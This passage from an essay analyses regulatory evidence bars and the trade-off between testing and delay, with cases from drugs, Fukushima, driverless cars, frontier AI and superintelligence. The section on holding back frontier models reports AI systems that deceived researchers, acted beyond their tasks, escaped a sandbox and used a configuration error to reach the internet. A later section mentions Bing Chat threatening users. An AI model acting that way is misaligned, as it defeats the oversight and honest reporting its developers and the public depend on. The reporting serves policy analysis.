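(chance of an undetected fault) × (share of faults a month of testing finds) × (deaths the fault would cause)

is greater than the expected number of lives the system would save in that month. The next table changes only the number of deaths the fault would cause.

| Deaths if the system is faulty | Months of testing worth doing | Chance of an undetected fault at release | Expected lives forgone |
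|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 5% | 45 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.6% | 180 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 0.08% | 315 |
| 1,000,000 | 11 | 0.005% | 495 |

A fault 1,000 times as deadly justifies 11 times as much testing. The increase is this small because each month of testing is assumed to halve the remaining danger, which is optimistic. Testers usually find the easy faults first and may be unable to find others. If half of the possible faults appeared only in patients unlike those in the tests, the first month would avert 25 deaths instead of 50, and even one month of testing would do more harm than good. Model uncertainty can therefore be a reason not to wait if the developer plans only to run more of the same tests.

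The calculation also changes if the harm is easy to stop. If the regulator would notice the fault and shut the system down after 100 deaths, a month of testing would prevent 5 expected deaths but forgo saving 45 lives.

### Slower and faster drug approval

Economists have tried to measure both sides of this trade-off for drugs. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, the US Congress began requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked, not only that it was safe. It also ended a rule that let companies start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within a set time.

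Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, compared the years before and after the law. The number of new drugs fell from about 41 a year in 1951–62 to about 16 a year in 1963–70, although a model he fitted to the earlier years predicted no such fall. He used sales to test whether the law had at least kept out useless drugs. If many of the older drugs had been useless, doctors should have stopped prescribing them as they gained experience, but he found little sign of this. He concluded that the law had cost patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on prescription drugs.

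Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins published a critical comment on the study in 1975. One weakness of the study is that it relies on sales to show whether a drug works. Many patients recover without treatment, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years and believe it helps. The study's comparison over time is also doubtful, because the number of new drugs was already falling before 1962, and thalidomide would probably have made companies and doctors more careful even without a new law.

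Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) dealt with part of this problem by comparing the United States with Britain, which had not tightened its rules in the same way. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If British companies faced the same scientific difficulties as American ones, those difficulties explain a threefold fall, and something specific to the United States halved productivity again. The law is the most likely cause, although a comparison of two countries can't rule out others.

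Thirty years later, the United States moved in the other direction with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Under the act, drug companies pay the FDA fees, which it uses to hire more reviewers, and the agency aims to meet deadlines for its decisions. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) used sales data to estimate that patients and companies gained the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from having drugs on the market sooner. As an extreme upper limit on the harm, they attributed to the law all the damage done by drugs that companies submitted under it and later withdrew for safety reasons, which came to about 56,000 years of life.

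The benefit is large even compared with that pessimistic figure, but the two don't measure quite the same thing. Philipson and colleagues converted money, including the companies' extra profits, into years of life. They also counted harm only from drugs that companies withdrew, so they missed any harm from drugs that stayed on sale.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn looked for this kind of harm. After the law passed, the FDA made many of its decisions in the last weeks before a deadline. The odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the final two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

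Safety withdrawals were rare, so these figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed the data, but a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Difficult applications may take longer and be more likely to involve dangerous drugs, which could explain part of the difference.

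Both findings may well be right. Hiring more reviewers lets an agency reach the same decision sooner without losing evidence, whereas a deadline can make it decide before it has finished examining the evidence. A regulator that wants to reduce the harm from delay should therefore first cut the time when nobody is learning anything, such as the months an application spends waiting for a reviewer.

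### Electricity prices after Fukushima

Japan shut down its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 and replaced their output mainly with imported fossil fuels. Electricity prices rose, by as much as 38% in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions to estimate the effect on deaths. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The researchers estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities with 28% of Japan's population. The same rate nationwide would mean about 4,600 deaths.

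They pointed out that higher prices had killed more people than the accident itself. But judging the shutdown requires comparing those deaths with the deaths it could have prevented from another accident. If the reactors had a 1% chance of another major accident in those four years, that accident would have had to kill about 460,000 people for the shutdown to save lives on balance. Even allowing for the cost of evacuating towns, it is hard to justify closing every reactor for so long. Closing them for a few months to inspect their flood defences would have been much easier to justify, because the inspections could have shown which ones were safe to restart.

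### Driverless cars

RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared early and late release of driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their scenarios.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | About 90% safer |
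| Cars become about 90% safer | By 2035 | At release |
| Time until they drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves tried 500 sets of assumptions and found that releasing driverless cars early saved more lives than waiting in most cases over the short term, and in all cases over the long term. The main reason is that people replace their cars slowly. A car that goes on sale 20 years earlier reaches most drivers many years earlier, and by then it has improved. The researchers also assumed that driverless cars improve mainly through driving, so delaying their release would keep them from getting safer.

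RAND stresses that its model only calculates what follows from the user's assumptions and does not predict how fast the cars will improve or spread. Kalra also warned that one crash could cause a backlash that stopped the industry, and thought the cars should probably be released when they were somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Kalra's spouse was running a driverless-vehicle company when the study came out. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the company had influenced the work.

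We can now compare these assumptions with real crash data. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. It estimated that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

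More detailed figures from Waymo cover about 221 million miles through March 2026. Over that distance, its cars were in about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and human drivers would have been in about 50. With 3 crashes, the 95% upper confidence bound is 7.75, which is still 84% below the human figure. Sampling uncertainty is therefore no longer a serious objection to the claim that these cars have fewer serious crashes on the roads where they operate.

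Model uncertainty remains, because the comparison depends on an estimate of how often humans would have crashed. Waymo adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but it lacks the data to adjust fully for the time of day. For crashes with any injury, it also assumes that people fail to report 32% of them to the police. Without that correction the reduction would be about 73% instead of 82%, so most of the reduction doesn't depend on this assumption. The limited range of driving conditions is a bigger problem. The cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, as Quartz (2026) notes, and none of the cities in the data gets much snow, so the results are weak evidence of how safe the cars would be on a rural highway in winter.

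The data support RAND's optimism about safety more than its argument for early release. In RAND's early-release scenario, driverless cars go on sale when they are barely better than human drivers and become about 90% safer by 2035. Waymo's cars came close to this level by 2026, on a limited set of roads, after driving less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year. The cars evidently didn't need widespread use to become much safer. Waiting until they were nearly perfect might have meant waiting about six years instead of 20, and few people would have owned one in the first six years anyway.

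Keeping driverless cars rare from now on could do more harm than it has so far. If Waymo's reduction in serious crashes also applied to deaths, and to a tenth of all US driving, it would save about 3,500 lives a year. No one knows yet whether it would, because most of that driving is on roads where Waymo has little or no record.

RAND's comparison also assumes that a regulator would know when a car had become 10% safer than a human driver. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* found that developers would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate how safe their cars were. To have an even chance of showing a 10% improvement with 95% confidence, a company needs to drive far enough that human drivers would have had about 275 crashes of the relevant kind over the same distance. At the human crash rates in Waymo's data, this takes about 70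 million miles for crashes with any injury and 1.2 billion for those with serious injuries. For deaths, which occurred about 1.1 times per 100 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote, it takes 25 billion miles. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that rate would need 125 years to drive 25 billion.

A company can show far sooner that its cars are safer than human drivers if they are much safer. If its fleet had one fatal crash in 430 million miles, where human drivers would have had 4.7, the company could be 95% confident that the fleet was safer. Waiting for a safer car therefore also shortens the time needed to gather evidence, an advantage of late release that RAND's comparison leaves out.

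### Why the victims of delay are hard to identify

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, mostly in crashes that few people outside their communities heard about. A death caused by a driverless car gets national attention, and investigators can establish which car was involved and what its software did. But nobody can identify the people the same car would have saved if it had been on sale sooner.

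The medical system that saves 50 lives a month shows why. Suppose the disease it treats normally kills 1,000 people a month. That number would vary by about 32 from month to month by chance, so 50 deaths that the system could have prevented would be hard to detect in the statistics. Even if they were detected, no one could tell which 50 of the 1,000 patients would have lived. If a fault in the system killed 1,000 people in a month, the monthly total would double, and investigators could link many of the deaths to the system.

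Regulators respond to this difference. An official who approves a dangerous product can expect hearings, and lawsuits from people who know who harmed them, while an official who delays a good product rarely hears from the people it would have saved. AIDS patients in the 1980s were an exception. They knew which experimental drugs they wanted and how little time they had, and they protested outside the FDA's headquarters.

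Some victims of approval, like victims of delay, are hard to identify. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor couldn't tell whether Vioxx or another risk factor had caused a patient's heart attack, and it took large trials to expose the danger. If a regulator assigns early access by lottery, it can make a similar comparison to measure the harm from delay, by counting the additional deaths among those who had to wait. Without a lottery, it should at least estimate how many deaths another month of delay would cause before imposing it, and publish that estimate beside the expected deaths from approval.

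### Holding back frontier models

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

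OpenAI had already paused its most advanced training that August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment where the company runs experimental models (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day as Heath's article, also cited early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models, because one had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

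OpenAI explained its approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. Stronger evidence requirements slow its releases but give it more confidence when it does go ahead, according to a summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. A model moves from research to employee use to public release, and both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. Employee use gives OpenAI some evidence from real use while the public waits.

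Users probably lost little when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. They already had GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September, and by November they had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose the improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Astra would have been worth $100 million a month to users. A month's delay would then pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. OpenAI has not published estimates of the improvement's value or of how much risk the delay avoided, so outsiders can't check whether the delay was too long or too short. The case for holding the model back was still strong, because the tests had found specific faults that the company could try to fix.

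People lose more from a delay if the model would do something valuable that no existing model can. The delay also prevents less harm if a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime. A company that waits alone can keep its own model from doing harm, but the public may still face much the same risk.

### The timing of superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies this reasoning to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, many from ageing and disease that a superintelligence might cure, so refusing to develop it is not a safe option for people alive today.

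In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies. With a chance x of disaster, launching at once raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

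That compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets people wait while researchers make the technology safer, much lower risks justify a delay. About 2.5% of the people now alive would die during a year's wait, the annual death rate that goes with 40 remaining years of life. If researchers reduce the risk by a tenth each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk is down to about 19%. At that point, another year would cut the risk by about 2 percentage points, but about 2% of people would die who would otherwise have benefited from a successful launch.

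The table gives some of the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column follows from the same assumptions.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Risk at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 69% |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
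| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1% |

As in the medical example, the best length of the wait depends on how much people learn during it. Waiting is pointless if progress is slow, unless the starting risk is very high, and a short wait is enough if progress is fast. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers have built a system powerful enough to matter, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and pausing before full use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Under many of his assumptions, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

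In a later version of the model, developers don't know how dangerous the system is and run safety tests during the pause. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, instead of setting a date in advance. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

The results depend on how much people value the distant future. If they discount each later year by 3%, a life of 1,400 years is worth much less to them today, so with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. Bostrom also accepts that the best wait could lengthen to decades if ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing, since most people could then expect to survive the delay. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, although it could reverse the advice.

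In his reply, *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears dying in an AI catastrophe before 65, and he writes as one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom's model is meant to serve.

Other readers questioned the decision to count only people now alive. Bostrom set out to examine that one perspective, and in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he wrote that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". Counting future generations could justify a much longer wait. Suppose extinction counted as 100 times as bad because it would also prevent all future generations, while a delay still harmed only people alive today. If the risk fell by 10% a year, waiting would remain worthwhile until the risk was below 0.25%,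 which would take more than 40 years from a starting risk of 20%. An earlier model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity as a whole might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept even more. A company whose leaders expected to benefit personally might therefore launch sooner than the public should want.

A 40-year wait would be useful only if researchers kept reducing the risk for 40 years. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could fail to reduce the risk. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or computing power could build up and make progress dangerously abrupt once the pause ended. Pausing too early could also make people less willing to accept a later pause that would do more good.

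When a disaster would be unrecoverable, developers also can't use the easiest way of learning, which is to release a system, watch it and withdraw it if it does harm. They have to find the fault beforehand, and waiting doesn't help if their tests can't find it. In the medical example, suppose the fault would kill a million people and no test could detect it. The expected loss from releasing the system would be 100,000 lives however long the developer waited, and a sound system would take more than 160 years to save that many. The developer should then not release it until someone invents a better test.

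## How a bar that depends on evidence changes what developers test

The calculations so far take each test record as given, with 40,000 cases for A and 2,000 for B. In practice, developers choose how much to test, and they know the rule when they choose. They also tend to know more than the regulator about how good the product is. Economists treat this as a game in which the regulator announces a rule and each developer then does whatever benefits it most.

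### How much testing pays

Under the confidence-bound rule, a safe system with a true error rate of 0.05% has a 22% chance of passing with 3,000 test cases and a 98% chance with 40,000. A dangerous system with a true rate of 0.2% passes about 1 time in 400 with 3,000 cases and 1 time in 60,000 with 10,000. More testing therefore improves the odds of passing for developers of safe systems and reduces them for developers of dangerous ones.

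Whether a developer pays for more testing depends on what approval is worth. Suppose each test case costs $5. The table shows which of six test sizes, from 3,000 to 40,000 cases, earns a safe developer the most on average, and whether a developer whose system is just over the 0.1% bar would gain by applying.

| Value of approval | Best test for a safe system | Chance that it passes | Does a system just over the bar apply? |
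|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | none | – | no |
| $100,000 | 3,000 cases | 22% | no |
| $200,000 | 20,000 cases | 79% | no |
| $500,000 | 30,000 cases | 92% | yes, with 3,000 cases |
| $1,000,000 | 40,000 cases | 98% | yes, with 3,000 cases |

The same rule keeps out a safe system with a small market and attracts an unsafe one with a large market. The developer of the unsafe system also picks the smallest test. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) prove in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* that, in their model, any developer who knows their product falls short will choose the minimum sample if they apply at all, because the result of the smallest test depends most on luck.

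A regulator can therefore get some idea of a developer's confidence from the length of its test record. If approval is worth $1 million to B's developer, a short test is a little suspicious, because a developer confident in the system would have paid for a longer one. But the test may also be short because B is new or its developer has little money.

### A test that worthless products avoid

A developer with a worthless product will stay away if the chance of false approval, multiplied by the profit from approval, is less than the cost of the test. In *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016), the economist Aleksey Tetenov shows that a regulator can keep out every such developer by setting the chance of false approval at

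cost of the trial / profit from approval.

For a $50 million trial and a $1 billion profit, this is 5%. At that level, a worthless drug earns $50 million on average, which equals the cost of the trial. At 10%, its maker would expect to gain $50 million after paying for the trial, and at 2.5%, to lose $25 million.

The test then works mainly as a deterrent. If deterrence succeeds, nobody tests a worthless drug, so the regulator cannot approve one by mistake. Deterrence also gives a reason for the particular percentage, which statisticians usually take from convention.

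Tetenov puts the level at about 15% for an average drug in Phase III, the last and largest stage of trials before approval. His slides, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017), base this on a cost of $119.2 million and a profit of $802 million. The profit figure is actually average research spending per approved drug, which he uses because an earlier study found the two about equal. For drugs in the top tenth, which sell 5.5 times as much as the average, the level falls to 2.7%.

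This formula can conflict with a bar set by expected costs. At Montazerhodjat and Lo's best threshold for pancreatic cancer, 27.9%, a company with a $50 million trial would expect to profit from testing a worthless drug whenever approval was worth more than about $179 million. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, object that expected-cost calculations like Montazerhodjat and Lo's ignore how a looser standard changes which drugs companies test. The same arithmetic applies to the FDA's recent change. With $50 million in trial costs, requiring two successful trials deters companies from testing worthless drugs unless approval is worth more than $80 billion. Requiring one trial at the 2.5% level lowers that figure to $2 billion, though the confirmatory evidence that the FDA also wants would raise it.

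Tetenov shows that a regulator who knew the mix of potential applicants would always set a somewhat easier test than full deterrence requires, accepting a few slightly harmful products so that more good ones passed. The stricter test is close to the best choice only when bad ideas vastly outnumber good ones. He thinks they may, because almost anyone can propose a treatment worse than the existing one.

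### Rewards that grow with the evidence

Bates and colleagues show how much the share of approved drugs that are ineffective depends on which drugs developers test. In their example, a trial costs $10 million and passes 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval brings $100 million, makers of ineffective drugs expect to lose $5 million, so they don't run the trial. If approval brings $1 billion, they expect to gain $40 million, so they do. In that case, if there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs will be ineffective.

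One proposal is to replace the pass-or-fail decision with a licence that caps the developer's profit, and to raise the cap as the evidence gets stronger. For a product that does not meet the standard, the cap must average no more than the cost of the test. Dividing the cap by that cost gives an e-value, a score that averages at most 1 for such a product.

One such score for the prescription systems starts at 1, grows by 0.05% with each correct case and halves with each harmful error. After testing, B's score is about 1.36 and A's is about 456. At $5 a case, B's developer spent $10,000 on testing and could earn up to about $13,600, while A's developer spent $200,000 and could earn up to about $91 million. A developer whose system had a true error rate of 0.1% or more could expect a licence worth no more than it spent on testing.

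This sets a stricter bar for weaker evidence without a single passing point. It need not hold back good products much, because their scores grow exponentially as testing continues. Bates and colleagues also prove that if developers can pick any licence that meets the condition, and the standard is a single error rate, their best choice is an all-or-nothing licence. In effect, developers choose Tetenov's test at the level that suits their costs and market, even if the regulator doesn't know the market's size.

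However, a capped licence limits profit rather than harm, so a dangerous system with a small licence would still hurt the people who used it. The FDA does not cap profits, so the proposal would need new powers. The model leaves out lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs, which also deter bad applicants.

### Reporting only good results

Deterrence depends on the regulator seeing every test. A system with an error rate just above the allowed limit has about a 5% chance of handling 3,000 cases without an error. If its developer runs 20 such tests and submits only the best, the chance that at least one is perfect is 64%. Tetenov notes that if one attempt isn't profitable, further attempts aren't either, as long as each costs the full price. That protects against repeated $50 million trials, but a software developer may be able to rerun a test for almost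 nothing.

AI companies have done something similar on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let a few companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, choosing the best of 10 versions raised the top score by about 100 points. An experiment on the real site showed that entering several versions could raise a ranking even when the versions were identical. A leaderboard is not a safety test, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that selective testing or disclosure could become a problem in those tests too.

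A developer can also pick individual cases. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic sample selection*, ask what happens when a researcher collects a large sample and reports only the highest results. An evaluator who expects this can learn more than from a random sample of the same size. If scores are normally distributed, the best of several varies less than a single random score, so it is a more precise guide to quality once the evaluator has corrected for the selection. With some other distributions, selection always harms the evaluator.

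Their reassuring result doesn't carry over to harmful errors, which either occur or don't. An earlier version, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Strategic Sample Selection* (2018), notes that such yes-or-no data violate its assumptions. A developer whose system has a 0.2% error rate can run 4,000 cases, discard the eight or so errors and report 3,000 perfect results. Almost any other developer could do the same, so a regulator who expected this would learn almost nothing from the report. Evaluators may also fail to allow correctly for this selection. When *Persuasion Bias in Science* tested a related model in an experiment, participants playing researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but those playing evaluators did not.

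The usual remedy is to make developers register each test in advance, stating which system they will test, on which cases and how many times. The regulator can then count every missing result as an error. System A made 20 errors in 40,000 cases and the rule allows 29, so its developer could be missing up to nine results and still pass.

Registration seems to have made a large difference in medicine. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Better ordinary care may also have made it harder to show a benefit from new treatments, so registration probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

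Penalties for failing to report trial results do little if nobody imposes them. US law lets the FDA fine companies more than $10,000 a day for this. In a 2020 study in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found that sponsors had reported results on time for only 41% of 4,209 trials, that 64% had results reported at all, and that the FDA had not fined anyone. Refusing approval until the results arrive is simpler, because the delay then hurts the developer. This works only before approval, as the unfinished confirmatory trials of cancer drugs show.

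AI testing has no established equivalent. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for organising published test results, mentions a registration scheme called PREP-Eval that nobody had yet put into operation. It also warns that developers may present complete paperwork as proof of rigorous testing.

### Stopping when the results look good

A developer who checks the results repeatedly and stops at the first pass gets extra chances too. Four checks raised the chance of false approval from 5% to about 11% in the earlier example. Registering a fixed number of cases prevents this, but it forces developers to continue tests whose outcome is already clear.

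The e-value score is another solution. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* that unsafe developers can't profit from any stopping rule if the reward follows a score of this kind. For a system at or over the 0.1% bar, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks it. Being able to stop at any time requires more testing. A perfect system reaches 20 after about 6,000 cases, compared with 3,000 in a single fixed test.

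A regulator could also pay out the reward in stages. Suppose entry costs $10,000, and the developer may earn $50,000 when the score first reaches 10 and another $500,000 when it reaches 100. An unsafe developer has at most a 10% chance of the first payment and a 1% chance of the second. Each payment is therefore worth at most $5,000 to it on average, so it can't expect to recover more than the entry cost.

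Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study a problem that remains even when the regulator sees every result and interprets it correctly. The developer pays for the research and wants approval whether or not the product is good, so it stops testing as soon as the evidence is enough for approval. B, for example, is worth +0.97 per case if it is good and −1.37 if it is bad. A regulator who goes by the average benefit will approve it once the chance that it is good reaches about 59%. If B's developer stops there, the average benefit to patients is zero.

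The regulator could keep asking for more evidence and lose only time. Developers would anticipate this and abandon doubtful products sooner, including some good ones. Henry and Ottaviani find that both sides do better if the regulator commits in advance to a lower standard than it would otherwise hold out for. When research is expensive enough or delay is harmful enough, society may even do better if the developer can apply as soon as the evidence is barely sufficient, because fewer good products are lost. This result comes from a model, not from evidence on real agencies, but it gives a regulator a good reason to publish its bar and keep to it.

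### Tests that developers would rather not run

Once a system has passed, further testing can only cost its developer money. Suppose A's developer could test A on patients whose health has changed since their last visit, and thinks there is a 10% chance of finding a serious problem. If approval is worth $1 million and the rule doesn't require the test, running it would lose the developer $100,000 on average, plus the cost of the test.

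A rule can reverse this by assuming a high error rate for groups that nobody has tested. If the regulator assigned these patients an error rate of 2% until the developer showed otherwise, A's overall rate would be about 0.15% and A would fail. About 500 error-free cases from the group would bring it back under the bar. Under this rule, the developer would have about a 70% chance of approval if it ran the test and no chance if it didn't.

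This works for dangers the regulator can name. For other dangers, it depends on testers who try to find problems, and a developer's own staff may have little reason to. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that AI companies design their evaluations to confirm that a product is ready for launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways a company could avoid an unwelcome result, such as making little effort to bring out a model's abilities, skipping a relevant test or giving outside testers a weaker version. Companies may also withhold what they find. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023.

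The best evidence for independent testing comes from pollution inspections. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment shows that it matters who chooses and pays the tester, though AI auditors might not improve as much, because rechecking a smokestack reading is easier than rechecking a test for an unknown danger.

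### Newcomers and long records

A bar that depends on evidence favours companies that have already collected it. B's developer would need another 38,000 cases to match A's record, which would cost $190,000. If A is already in use at $4 a renewal, its developer earned $160,000 while collecting 40,000 cases, as many as in A's whole test. An established company may therefore welcome a stricter bar that it has already met.

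A deserves some of this advantage because its record provides more evidence about its safety. The rule is wasteful when it keeps out good products without stopping any bad ones. Hossain and colleagues show that a strict enough threshold deters every ineffective product, and that tightening it further drives away only effective products with small markets. For cancer drugs with revenue of about $5 billion, their model puts this threshold between 10% and 20%, well above the usual 5%. Their cost and revenue figures are rough, and they assume that companies know how well their drugs work.

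A regulator can help newcomers without lowering the bar by paying for part of the testing, as *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) proposes for products that would benefit society more than their developers. In the first table, a safe developer whose approval is worth $50,000 doesn't apply because the smallest test costs $15,000 and brings in only about $11,200 on average. A $4,000 subsidy would make applying worthwhile. Even with the subsidy, a developer whose system was just over the bar would lose about $8,500 on average by applying.

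The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 created a similar incentive for rare diseases, with tax credits for trials and seven years of exclusive sales. By the FDA's count, fewer than 10 drugs for rare diseases reached the market in the decade before the act, and more than 200 did in the 25 years after it. Advances in biology contributed, but companies clearly responded to the incentives. Staged approval also helps newcomers because it lets them collect evidence from paying users.

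### Cheap tests and monthly updates

AI developers can often test a system on simulated cases very cheaply. At 5 cents a case, a 3,000-case test costs $150. A system with twice the permitted error rate has a 0.25% chance of passing. If approval brings $1 million, that chance is worth about $2,500, so the developer would still apply.

The regulator can respond by demanding far more cases. A test of 100,000 would cost $5,000, which makes Tetenov's level 0.5%. The system could then make at most 74 errors, and a safe one would pass more than 99% of the time. Cheap testing therefore makes sampling uncertainty easier to deal with, provided the developer can't hide failed attempts. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus argue in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that if running another test costs almost nothing, the regulator also has to correct fully for the number of attempts. With 20 attempts allowed,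 the level for each would be 0.25% instead of 5%. But 100,000 simulated patients may all lack the same feature of real ones, which changing the level can't correct.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI providers. A provider pays an entry fee and receives a licence whose value depends on test results. The fee serves the same purpose as the cost of a drug trial. If a model could earn $1 billion and testing cost $10,000, the test would deter providers of unsafe models only if such models passed no more than once in 100,000 attempts. With a $10 million fee, a pass rate of 1 in 100 would be low enough. A flat fee of that size would shut out most small companies, so a regulator would probably have to tie it to expected revenue.

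Singh and colleagues also find that a provider can sometimes pass a list of separate requirements by mixing models that each fail it. Suppose a service must keep its error rate below 0.1% for both younger and older patients. One model has rates of 0.15% and 0.01%, and another has the reverse. Each fails, but a provider who sends patients to one or the other at random has a rate of 0.08% for both groups and passes. The researchers regard this as evasion, because neither model has improved. That is debatable here, since mixing lowers the risk for whichever group was worse off. They prove that a regulator can attract every compliant provider and deter every other one only if mixing failing systems never produces a passing one. A single bar on the average error rate meets this condition, but a list of separate requirements usually doesn't. When it doesn't, the regulator must either refuse some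 compliant providers or combine the requirements into one weighted score.

Their experiments used simulated data and a program that sorts photographs of birds, so they show that the mathematics works, but not how AI companies would behave. The theory fits a service like prescription renewal fairly well, because its errors can be counted and it can't operate without permission. It fits frontier models much less well, because nobody can count catastrophes that haven't happened, and a company that sets its own bar can lower it or use a rejected model internally. The developer may also not know whether the model is dangerous, in which case a rule designed to make it act on private knowledge works less well. Tetenov's result still holds if developers have reasonable beliefs about their products, but an overconfident company will apply anyway.

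Frequent updates make it unclear which version of a product the evidence describes. Suppose a service handles 10,000 renewals a month and its developer replaces the model every month. If cases from earlier versions don't count, a safe new version has only a 44% chance of passing on a month's cases. If they count in full, a decline can go unnoticed. After a year at an error rate of 0.05%, a new series of models with a rate of 0.2% would take about four months to fail. By then it would have made about 80 harmful errors, while the bar allows 40 over the same period.

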